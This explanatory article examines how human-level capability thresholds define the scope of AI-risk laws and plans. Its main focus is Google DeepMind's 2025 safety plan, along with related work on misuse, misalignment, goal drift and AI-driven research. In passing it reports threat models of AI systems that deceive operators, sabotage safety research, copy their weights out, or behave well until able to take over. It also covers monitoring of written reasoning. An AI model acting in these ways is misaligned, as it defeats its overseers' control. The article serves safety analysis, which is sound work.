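# Defining AI risk by human-level capabilities: what the definition includes and what it leaves out

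## What it means to limit AI risk to human-level systems

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm in many ways, from a chatbot giving bad medical advice to humans losing control of machines more capable than they are. No law, research plan or official report covers all of them. Each has a scope that defines which systems and harms it covers. Many scopes compare machines with people. They include systems that can do what humans, or skilled humans, can do, and give less weight or none to systems that can't. Writers often express this comparison with the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

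A law needs a scope so that people can tell whether its duties bind them. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into four parts: what the law regulates, whom, where and from when. A human-level threshold concerns the first part, which lawyers call material scope. A research plan needs a scope because developers have to choose which harms justify precautions. They can deal with most harms by releasing a product in stages, watching what goes wrong and repairing it, but some harms are too large to wait for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, points out that measures taken in advance rest on limited evidence and so are more likely to backfire.

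### Which people, which tasks, which arithmetic

Anyone who applies the term "human-level" has to settle three things it leaves open, even though it sounds like a single threshold.

The term "human-level" leaves open which people are the standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that humans differ so much in ability, education, culture and access to tools that "at the level of a human" has no fixed reference point. Definitions in use choose very different reference points. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) chose a well-educated adult and ruled out the pooled knowledge of all such adults as too high a bar. Google DeepMind's plan uses a scale called Levels of AGI and takes the top 1% of skilled adults as its standard. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, sets the highest bar of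 these. Its "full" AGI performs essentially every cognitive task at or above the level of top experts, a standard Aguirre grants no human meets.

The choice of tasks varies just as much. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that tests AI models, quotes an early definition from 1997 that refers to industrial and military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out both physical skills and specialised economic know-how because they want to measure the mind. Their ten abilities come from a standard theory of human intelligence and include musical judgment, reaction time and control of a mouse pointer, but not breaking into computer networks. That omission is not a flaw in a measure of general intelligence, but deciding which systems are dangerous would be a different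 use of the list.

Whether a system counts as human-level can also depend on its cost. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from a research group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes machines that reproduce human work at any price from those that do so at a human wage. The cheaper machines matter for employment and economic growth, but even the expensive ones matter when asking whether a system might acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction. AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

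The remaining choice is how to combine the scores, which popular definitions usually leave out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a phrase like "exceeds humans on most tasks" doesn't specify which tests to use, how to combine the results or what counts as success. The person making the claim supplies these afterwards. To see how much this choice matters, suppose three systems take the same ten tests, and each score is a percentile, so 55 means "better than 55% of people".

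| System | Scores on ten tasks | Average | In scope if the average is at least 50? | In scope if any task is at 99 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 55 on all ten | 55 | Yes | No |
| Q | 99 on two, 30 on eight | 43.8 | No | Yes |
| R | 99.9 on one, cannot attempt the other nine (0) | about 10 | No | Yes |

Both rules are fair readings of "human-level", but they classify the three systems in opposite ways, and neither takes account of what the tasks are. Leaving out Q matters little if its two strong subjects are chess and verse. But if they are finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them, the averaging rule excludes the most worrying of the three systems while including a mediocre all-rounder.

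Real measurements behave in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted their ten abilities equally and took the plain average, which gave 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, OpenAI models from 2023 and 2025 that later systems have overtaken. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, took these scores and changed only the arithmetic, using a family of averages with one adjustable exponent:

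M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, so a strength can make up for a weakness. As p falls, weak scores lower the result more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p nears 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. System P scores 55 at every value of p. Q falls from 43.8 at the ordinary average to 38.1 at the geometric mean, 34.9 at the harmonic mean and 30 in that limit. In Fourati's calculation, GPT-5 fell from 58% at the ordinary average (the small difference from 57% is in the paper itself) to 16% at the geometric mean and zero at the harmonic mean. Fourati prefers to average the results over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gave 24%.

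Fourati argues for the stricter calculation because mental abilities depend on one another, so a mind without working memory cannot reason well however much it knows. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on a hard test of abstract reasoning, where two versions of the model reached about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because a single benchmark can be close to a composite score by chance. The argument is better as an account of what "general" means. It is misleading as a guide to danger, because stricter calculations put systems like Q and R further out of scope.

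Averages work fairly well for people because human abilities tend to rise and fall together. According to *The Yale Review*'s *Jagged Intelligence*, one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in current AI. Researchers call these uneven capabilities "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to measure them. For each task, it subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people vary. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a test of visual reasoning. The mean of these results, 0.49, is slightly above the human average and describes neither of them. The two results also use different human baselines, since the mathematics baseline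 is a group of experts and the visual reasoning baseline is not.

Morris and colleagues' method also shows the limits of measuring AI against human performance. Some models outperform people by so much that their raw scores would outweigh everything else, so the method caps scores, for example at three standard deviations. Percentiles have the same limit, because a system slightly better than the best person alive and a system a thousand times better both score 100.

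### Why people serve as the line

One reason to compare AI systems with people is convenience, which matters in a rule that many people must follow. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence, and a century of psychological testing has produced instruments for measuring human abilities. Nobody has comparable experience with any other scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also presents, and then criticises, the practical argument that if a system produces expert-grade work across a wide range of paid occupations, further debate about whether it is truly general seems merely metaphysical.

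A more substantial reason is that human abilities are already enough to run governments, armies and companies, and to do the research that produces new weapons, medicines and AI systems. A machine with the same range of abilities could do these things too. Aguirre's essay describes full AGI as able to carry out original research or manage a firm without help. Because software also runs fast and is easy to copy, a system that only matched people on each task could still produce results that no group of people has. On this view, human-level capability is sufficient for very large effects. Much of the disagreement about scope is over whether it is also necessary.

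A specialised system may also be easier to contain, because it depends on people to connect its one skill to the rest of the world. Morris and colleagues reason that a very uneven system may lack the breadth to carry out a plan across several fields by itself, and so may pose less risk of escaping human control than an evenly capable one. They add that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, rarely require only one skill. This is still a hypothesis, and they call for empirical work to test it. Burden and Hernandez-Orallo, in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, accept that narrow AI, meaning systems for one task or field, carries risks, but say that general systems seem to pose safety problems of their own. Even *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, concedes that loss of control relies on AGI.

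A related argument, and perhaps the best one for putting the line near human ability in particular, concerns oversight. A competent person can check the work of a system that is weaker than they are. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder once a system's abilities exceed the overseer's, and harder still as the gap widens. The problem therefore changes near human level, even if gradually and at different times for different tasks.

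All these arguments are stronger if dangerous abilities arrive together. In *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence*, Krakovna says that long-term planning, scientific research, manipulation and deception can in principle develop separately, but that all of them will probably grow as developers build larger systems. A threshold for general ability would then be a reasonable proxy for many hazards at once. Morris and colleagues defend a modest version of this idea. They treat AGI as a minimum level that all of a system's abilities meet, while some far exceed it. They take a rise in this minimum as a warning that dangerously strong individual abilities have become more likely, but they also say that people who track only the minimum could be surprised by those abilities.

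### The case against the term

Critics on the forum LessWrong want to abandon the phrase "human-level intelligence." The post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* argues that the phrase encourages two opposite errors. People dismiss a real ability, such as explaining jokes, because the system lacks an unrelated one, such as inventing a salsa recipe. Or they compare the system with the best specialists in each field, a standard no human meets. An AI can be dangerous without being a great composer or art historian. The post adds that the phrase may suggest consciousness, which has no bearing on whether a system can do damage.

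Readers of the post disagreed about what the phrase meant. One had always taken it to mean the level of the median or mean person. Another proposed anything between the 10th and the 100th percentile of people at the tasks under discussion. By that definition, a good program for the board game Diplomacy is human-level at Diplomacy, and a chess program is superhuman at chess. The post's author saw no reason why passing the median should matter more than passing an IQ of 95, 107 or 126. This seems right, since being smarter than half of humanity is not a natural threshold. The second reader still defended using the phrase in hypothetical discussions for systems that are neither clearly below nor clearly above people in broad ability, but accepted that such systems may never exist.

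AI Impacts points out that if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, the first machine to qualify will be far better than people at many of them, because it qualifies only once its weakest skill reaches human level. The effects predicted of such a machine may therefore appear before it technically exists, so a definition of AI risk that requires every skill could apply too late. This is a more serious problem for anyone setting the scope of AI risk than the vagueness of the term. A machine can also match human results without matching each human skill. Chess programs beat world champions by searching enormous numbers of positions, long before anyone could credit them with a grandmaster's judgment.

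The critics disagree about what should replace the phrase. Moeller, in another forum post, would drop "human-level" and keep "AGI", arguing that the adjective leads people to expect something rather like a human. The policy researcher Helen Toner would drop "AGI" as well. She argues that the term pointed in a useful direction when the technology was far off, but that current systems satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others, so that in 2026 some serious people could believe AGI had arrived while others believed it was a decade away. Toner prefers concrete milestones, each with a reason why it would matter, such as AI that fully automates AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

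Krakovna proposes talking about capabilities instead of intelligence. A commenter on that post noted that listeners may then ask why anyone would build a system that is good at deceiving people. Developers may not be able to simply leave that ability out, because training for broad usefulness may produce it without anyone intending it. Explaining why abilities arise together also sounds much like talking about intelligence. Naming separate skills therefore makes a rule clearer but makes it somewhat harder to understand where the skills come from.

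Much of this criticism applies to the phrase "human-level" when it is left undefined. A definition that specifies which people and tasks to use, and how to calculate the comparison, is no longer vague and need not mislead anyone about consciousness. The remaining objection is that even an exact threshold can be set in the wrong place.

### Six tests for a scope definition

Lawyers have terms for both kinds of failure. Schuett drew six requirements for legal definitions from European and American law and from good legislative practice. These requirements work equally well for judging the scope of a research plan or report.

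- *Over-inclusiveness.* A definition must not take in cases that its purpose does not require. In the European Union this follows from the principle of proportionality, which forbids measures that go further than their aim. Many definitions of AI fail here because they cover programs that merely play games.
- *Under-inclusiveness.* A definition must not leave out cases that its purpose does require. Schuett's example is a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. It does not achieve its goals, so it falls outside any definition of AI as the successful pursuit of goals, and it is dangerous for exactly that reason.
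- *Precision.* One must be able to determine clearly whether a given case falls under the definition.
- *Understandability.* People without expert knowledge should be able, at least in principle, to apply it.
- *Practicability.* Applying it should take little effort and use information that people typically have. A court cannot hold a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, every time a case turns on the definition.
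- *Flexibility.* The definition should survive technical progress.

Schuett found that existing definitions of AI did not meet the first three requirements. Many refer to human intelligence, and scholars dispute what that is. Definitions by capability did better. He judged them precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, but still both over- and under-inclusive, because the same ability can be harmless in one setting and hazardous in another. For example, an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects. He doubted that any definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could meet the requirements, mainly because it would be too vague. He suggested that lawmakers instead define particular abilities that might lead to AGI, such as an agent's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly.

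Schuett calls these verdicts subjective, and part of the pessimism now looks dated. The framework of Hendrycks and colleagues is much more precise than anything available to him then, with a list of abilities and a stated pass mark of 100%. That precision makes it less practicable, because somebody has to test dozens of narrow abilities by hand and judge each result. This is reasonable for a research group but hard to imagine in a courtroom. A definition based on human-level abilities is more flexible than one that names a technique, because human abilities change more slowly than AI techniques.

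Defining AI risk by human-level capabilities is most open to the objection that it leaves too much out. The definition may exclude systems below human level, including crude programs that control something dangerous, and specialised systems that surpass every expert in one field but can do nothing else. It may not adequately cover systems far above human level, where methods that work at human level could stop working. It may also omit harms that do not depend on capability, such as damage that builds up slowly from the way institutions use ordinary software.

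### Capability thresholds and severity thresholds

Some risks that a human-level definition seems to exclude are left out because the harm is too small. Many plans and laws set both a capability threshold, the level of ability at which duties or safeguards begin, and a severity threshold, the size of harm below which they do not consider a risk, whatever system causes it. A hazard has to meet both thresholds to be in scope.

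Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the most principled rule would directly limit risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Such a rule might, for example, prohibit an AI system from raising the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries limit risk this way. Under American aviation rules, failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks that reliably, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to check. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is even easier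 to check but a much poorer guide to risk, so they would use it only as a first filter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks.

Capability is therefore a substitute for risk, which people cannot measure well. Severity is one half of risk, and published thresholds for it differ widely. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. OpenAI's framework refers to thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still finds that too vague, because it attaches no probabilities to particular risks. Google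 DeepMind's plan does not specify a threshold for "severe harm", but says that a self-driving car crash falls below it, since fatal crashes with human drivers happen regularly.

That crash shows why the capability and severity thresholds need separate treatment. Even if the plan lowered its capability level to include every self-driving car on the road, the crash would still be out of scope because it falls below the severity threshold. A weak automated system that could kill thousands of people would meet any of these severity thresholds, so only a capability threshold would exclude it.

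The wording of a severity threshold can exclude things too. According to an analysis of the Californian bill for the State Assembly, the deaths or damage must arise from a single incident. Harm that accumulates over years through many small events would therefore fall outside the definition, however large the total, and no change to the law's capability criteria would bring it in. The Act imposes duties only on developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, though according to its findings, less capable models may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

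## Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, set at the top 1% of skilled adults

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published its safety plan in April 2025. The plan covers severe harm, which Shah and colleagues define as incidents that significantly harm humanity. They set their standard at the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They also list the risks their methods address, those they are postponing and those they leave out, and give reasons for these decisions.

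### The scale behind the 1%

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well, and is rated as either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
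| 0: No AI | Not rated | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
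| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Level 4 is therefore very hard to reach, since a person in the top 1% of chemists is rarely also in the top 1% of lawyers.

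A general system is rated at a level only if it reaches that level on most tasks, so a few excellent skills can't make up for many weak ones. Of the three hypothetical systems compared earlier, P would be Competent, Q would be Emerging despite two skills at the 99th percentile, and R would be Exceptional but narrow. None would be the kind of system Shah and colleagues have in mind. Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, except that the share will probably be very high but below 100%.

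Others have tried to fill these gaps. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to having only two values for generality and proposed five. A follow-up by Google researchers, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that AGI should match, which would help settle what tasks count.

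Shah and colleagues cite the 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues for the claim that many of the most severe risks are likely to emerge at Level 4, but that paper offers little support for it. Morris and colleagues give one example, a system that outperforms its operators at many tasks and might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal, and they call for a fuller analysis. They also think risks below Level 3 probably stem more from human actions, including malicious use. Misuse is one of the two risks the plan concentrates on, so on their view much of that risk arises before Level 4.

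Shah and colleagues write that different severe harms depend on different capabilities, so they can't name one level at which the risks emerge. They use Level 4, the 99th percentile, only as an illustration. For misuse, they test models for particular dangerous abilities under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, whatever the model's overall level. Systems below the 99th percentile can therefore still raise concern, and that level mainly shows roughly how far up the scale the plan extends. The plan excludes many weaker systems separately, by covering only foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses.

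The scale also doesn't measure how people use a system. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool that a person fully controls to AI as an independent agent. More capable models make more autonomy possible, but designers choose how much to allow. A Level 4 system that only answers questions would have the same capability rating as one that runs a company's servers, although the second could do far more damage unprompted.

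Google DeepMind's researchers do not all define AGI at the same level of capability. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which announced the plan, defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study of what might follow AGI, sets it at the level of the median human, which it equates with Level 2. The plan is set at Level 4, which leaves some margin above both definitions.

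### What the plan covers

The plan focuses mainly on misuse and misalignment. Misuse means that a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, for example by helping to attack the computers that run a power grid. Misalignment means that the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. "Knowingly" has a broad technical sense here that covers any information contained in the model, including biases the model could not report if asked.

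Shah and colleagues group risks by remedy, so they split some familiar categories. The first International AI Safety Report, for example, treats loss of control as one kind of risk. Under the plan, loss of control counts as misuse if a person deliberately sets an AI system loose, and as misalignment if the system escapes against everyone's wishes. If people gradually hand over decisions until they have lost control, it counts as a structural risk, which the plan doesn't cover.

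The plan covers chatbots, models that reason at length before answering, and agents that act through software tools, though the details differ. For example, an agent with tools for scanning networks could more easily copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the company's computers. Developers therefore need to control which tools agents can use, a precaution that matters less for chatbots.

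Shah and colleagues also include abilities and concepts that people can't easily understand without help. Their main answer is amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. For example, a person might not be able to tell whether a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is good. But two copies of a model could each point out flaws in the other's answers, and a human judge might then follow an argument they could not have found alone. Shah and colleagues think this could work for systems moderately more capable than the overseer, even if it would fail for superintelligence. They don't define "moderately", so the upper limit of the plan's scope is unclear.

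The plan also includes some recursive improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. It covers AI that does the same kinds of research as people do, including the danger that a misaligned system might sabotage that research.

### What it postpones and what it excludes

Shah and colleagues postpone three subjects. One is goal drift, a change in an AI system's goals during use. A model that reasoned powerfully enough might revise its basic concepts of the world, which could shift goals expressed in the old concepts. Safety training might then stop working even though nobody had retrained the model. Shah and colleagues postpone goal drift because they judged models too weak at learning during use. They do cover goal misgeneralisation, a related problem in which a model seems to have the right goal in training but pursues a different one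 in unfamiliar situations.

The plan also postpones addressing the risks of AI systems that edit their own weights. Google DeepMind expects that, for the foreseeable future, AI will improve AI through ordinary research, such as writing code and running experiments.

The third subject is superintelligence. Shah and colleagues expect it to have abilities that nobody has identified yet, so they can't design safeguards against those abilities. They also think automated researchers may have replaced human ones by then. Aligned AI systems would design and align their successors, which Shah and colleagues call bootstrapping. This depends on developers having aligned the earlier systems. The plan's backup measures, such as monitoring and restricted access, are meant to stop an untrustworthy system from causing severe harm, but they can't make it do its best at safety research.

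Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks for a different reason: each needs its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't supply. These harms come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and nobody could prevent them just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards. Examples include gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly cede political and economic control to AI, and surveillance that keeps dictatorships in power.

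That is a sensible way for a company to divide up work, but it doesn't suggest that the harms are small or unlikely. The exclusion also has nothing to do with human-level capability, since lowering the plan's level from the 99th percentile to the 50th would not bring any structural risks into scope. It would not bring in mistakes either, meaning harm that a system causes without knowing it. Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent the severe cases.

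### The argument for waiting

The case for postponing some risks depends on four claims:

1. AI will not stop improving at human level, so the postponed risks deserve attention at some point.
2. General capabilities grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort.
3. People will therefore see dangerous abilities coming before they are strong enough to cause severe harm.
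4. Safety research can speed up along with the rest of AI research, which leaves time to respond.

If all four are true, waiting has an advantage, because researchers can design better safeguards once they know how an ability arises. Early measures can also turn out to be wrong. Rohin Shah, the plan's first author, gave an example in an interview recorded in December 2025 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Two or three years earlier, he said, many researchers wanted to train models on more writing about AI alignment so that the models could help with alignment research. Opinion has since moved towards filtering such writing out. Shah was speaking for himself and not for Google.

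The claim that AI will pass human level is the easiest to accept. Shah and colleagues note that the best chess program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. That gap gives the program an expected score of 98.8% against that player. They found no principled reason why AI should stop at human level in other fields.

Genewein and colleagues also think a plateau near human level is unlikely. But they add that even without superhuman individual systems, enough fast copies of a human-level system might together amount to superintelligence. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They don't know whether this trend can continue for long enough. If it does, running more copies could take the world from systems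 within the plan's scope to a superintelligent collective, without any new ability in a single model to serve as a warning.

### Smooth progress and sudden abilities

The assumption of continuity is harder to assess. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will not leap ahead when the inputs to AI development rise gradually, but they do not assume that progress will be slow. They accept some surprises, provided they are rare, limited to a narrow skill, and too small to take a model from useless to reliable in one step.

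The evidence for this is fairly good when researchers average over many tasks. Gadre and colleagues, whom the plan cites, predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power used to train the model. Owen's predictions for broad benchmarks, made across a tenfold increase in computing power, were off by up to 20 points. That is accurate enough to show a general trend, but the margin is wide if a safeguard has to be ready when a model reaches a particular score.

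Performance on single tasks is less predictable. Shah and colleagues found a few cases in which accuracy rose from the level of guessing to more than 90%, including GPT-3's on a set of mathematical word problems. In the two cases they describe, training compute had risen about tenfold or more, a larger step than developers usually take between models.

Some sudden jumps come from how researchers score a task. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is correct. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95% and then to 99%, its success on the whole task rises from 11% to 60% and then to 90%. If researchers scored each step separately, the same improvement would look modest.

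This explanation is less reassuring than it seems, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because people often care about whether the whole task is completed. A cyberattack that fails at the last step may do no damage. Researchers can therefore use smooth progress as a warning only if they have already worked out which steps matter and are measuring them. Users may also discover a new technique that makes models already on the market much more capable, which would give many people an ability that the developer had never tested for.

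People may foresee a capability but not how a system will use it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah thought an unexpected leap in capability unlikely, but said that the tendency to behave badly could change considerably from one model to the next because small changes late in training can have large effects. He also accepted that a misaligned system might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed at taking over. Safety methods would then have to work the first time anyone used them on a system that powerful. He still expects to have studied many of the underlying problems by then, such as the difficulty of supervising superhuman work, but he said that the success of alignment methods on current systems is not much evidence about those later problems.

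### When AI does the research

Because continuity refers to inputs, progress can be perfectly smooth in the plan's sense and still leave people very little time. AI systems that do AI research are themselves an input. Shah and colleagues use a model from economics to show what could happen:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and I is research effort. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as software improves, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and θ is a constant. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers c, then research effort grows with software efficiency, so I = cA. Putting this into the equation gives:

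dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

The result depends on the ratio r = λ/β. Each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the one before if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1. Suppose λ exceeds β by 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year. Each later doubling then takes about 71% as long as the previous one, and the eleventh takes 11 days. A safety team that needs six months to respond to a new problem would be too slow from the fourth doubling onward.

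Nobody knows the value of r for AI research. Shah and colleagues cite estimates by Erdil and colleagues, who found 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates for several other kinds of software were above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model ignores the need for experiments that use a lot of computing power, so it may overestimate how fast growth will be. It also assumes a fixed supply of computers, which may lead to an underestimate. Genewein and colleagues add that AI can't speed up chip manufacturing without limit, and that self-improvement might stall if researchers have no equally fast way to judge whether each new system is better.

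Shah and colleagues propose using AI for safety research as well. They expect AI to speed up both kinds of research at similar rates in the near future, probably, because the two share many tasks, such as running experiments and creating datasets. In the longer term, they say, it is hard to predict which will benefit more. If capabilities research gains more, developers may need to invest more in automating safety research, but they leave how to do that to future work. Their argument for dealing with superintelligence later is weak here, because it relies partly on their expectation that safety research will keep pace, and they leave that question to future work too.

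Shah also said in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI might speed up safety research more than governance. Safety research looks a lot like capabilities research, so the same AI systems should be able to do both. Governance needs different skills, and he doubted that society would be willing to use AI to speed it up. Even if technical researchers had solutions in time, governments might not be ready to require them or to stop a dangerous project.

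### Dangerous abilities assembled from parts

The plan's approach to misuse also assumes that dangerous abilities will arise in frontier models built by a few central developers. A developer can then restrict access to the model, monitor its users and train it to refuse harmful requests. Shah and colleagues concede that this approach could fail if a dangerous ability came from combining several components that were each easy to reproduce. An attacker could rebuild the protected component without its safeguards.

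*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind paper, develops a broader version of this problem. It argues that general intelligence might first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is generally intelligent. Its example is a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. The group can produce the report even if no single agent could. People might fill some of the network's remaining gaps by doing narrow tasks.

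If general intelligence arose this way, tests of individual models would not detect it. A network might improve gradually as agents gained skills, or suddenly when someone introduced better software for dividing up the work. Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would recognise the change straight away. They propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that work closely together. The scenario therefore conflicts with the assumptions of smooth, visible progress and central development.

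Such networks may not escape central control soon. Tomašev and colleagues argue that businesses will prefer cheap specialised agents to expensive frontier models, which would give the network varied skills. But Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial. The members are often copies of one general model with different instructions, and the group gains speed mainly because they work in parallel. The model's developer can still monitor it and restrict access, so the plan's assumption holds better for these groups than the word "network" suggests.

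A network can be dangerous without being generally intelligent. The plan's approach to misuse would fail if somebody assembled just one harmful ability from easily obtained parts, which requires much less than the general intelligence Tomašev and colleagues discuss. The safeguards they propose, such as agent markets separated from the open internet and records of each agent's reputation, would help where somebody runs the market and can enforce its rules. But they would do little to stop an attacker who assembled the parts in private.

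No human-level threshold for individual systems handles this case well. Each component could be far below the 99th percentile, or could be an ordinary program with no intelligence. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the components, but also a vast number of harmless systems that nobody would combine into anything dangerous. Testing the combined system would fit the hazard better, although regulators would have to know that the combination existed.

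### Goal drift and the ability to learn

Shah and colleagues gave three pieces of evidence that models were too weak at learning during use for goal drift to be an urgent concern. The first was a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that AI would lag behind people in this ability for a long time. The second was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The third was that current models are designed to process text in parallel, which makes training fast but reduces their capacity for long chains of reasoning.

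The puzzles have turned out to be a weak reason to wait. OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC-AGI in December 2024, before the plan was published. The 18% or so that Fourati cited for GPT-5 came from a harder second version, but Google reported 84.6% on that version for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. Testers have since moved on to a third version, built from interactive games, for models such as GPT-6 Astra. These results show that a test designed to be hard for AI can stop being hard within a year or two. They don't show that goal drift is happening, because a model that learns a puzzle's rule from a few examples is still a long way from one that rethinks its whole picture of the world.

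The argument from model design has lasted better. Genewein and colleagues (2026) still list continual learning, the ability to keep building skills through experience, among the things that current AI lacks, though they say many researchers are working hard to supply it. Postponing the problem of goal drift therefore still looks defensible, but mainly because of this technical limit. Shah and colleagues recommend that researchers keep measuring continual learning so that they notice when goal drift becomes more plausible.

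This deferral is also hard to reconcile with the plan's capability level. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks a general system can do, so a Level 4 system would be expected to learn about as well as the top 1% of skilled adults, or at least come close. Shah and colleagues postpone goal drift because models can't yet learn well enough during use. They acknowledge that humans can learn this way, but say their approach does not address systems that do so strongly. The conflict is only partial, because a system might learn new skills through retraining, which gives its developers a chance to test it again. But a system that learned on the job as a skilled person does would fit the plan's headline level while posing a risk that the plan leaves for later.

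### Changes since 2025

The company's safety team has not replaced the plan. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) still calls it the best place to read about the team's overall vision. But the team's priorities have changed. It used to favour alignment methods that it thought could scale to superintelligence, and avoided work on the immediate problems of Gemini, Google's main family of models. It now has a group that works closely with the Gemini developers.

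One reason is that Shah and Farquhar want to be ready in case near-future Gemini models directly drive AI research. Aligning those models would then matter a great deal, since they would help to produce their successors. This fits the plan's idea of bootstrapping, but it also moves the difficult step closer, because the next few versions of a commercial product might have to be trustworthy enough to help align the models that follow them.

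The team has also put more work into monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Shah and Farquhar argue that models have to write down their reasoning to succeed at difficult tasks, which gives people a chance to spot a harmful plan. To prepare for new designs that might remove this chance, the team developed a measure called opaque serial depth, which estimates how far the argument still applies to a new design. The measure also matters for goal drift, because the plan's remaining argument for postponing that risk relies on current designs being unable to do much step-by-step reasoning internally.

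Researchers at the company have begun to study the systems that the plan postponed. Genewein and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the plan, describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. Their definition requires a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, which is far more than beating every individual. They aim mainly to map how such a system might arise and what might slow its development, rather than to design safeguards. They consider it unclear whether self-improving AI would quickly stall or continue far past human level, and they recommend measuring how much AI research AI already does.

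## Two US bills that define superintelligence by human performance

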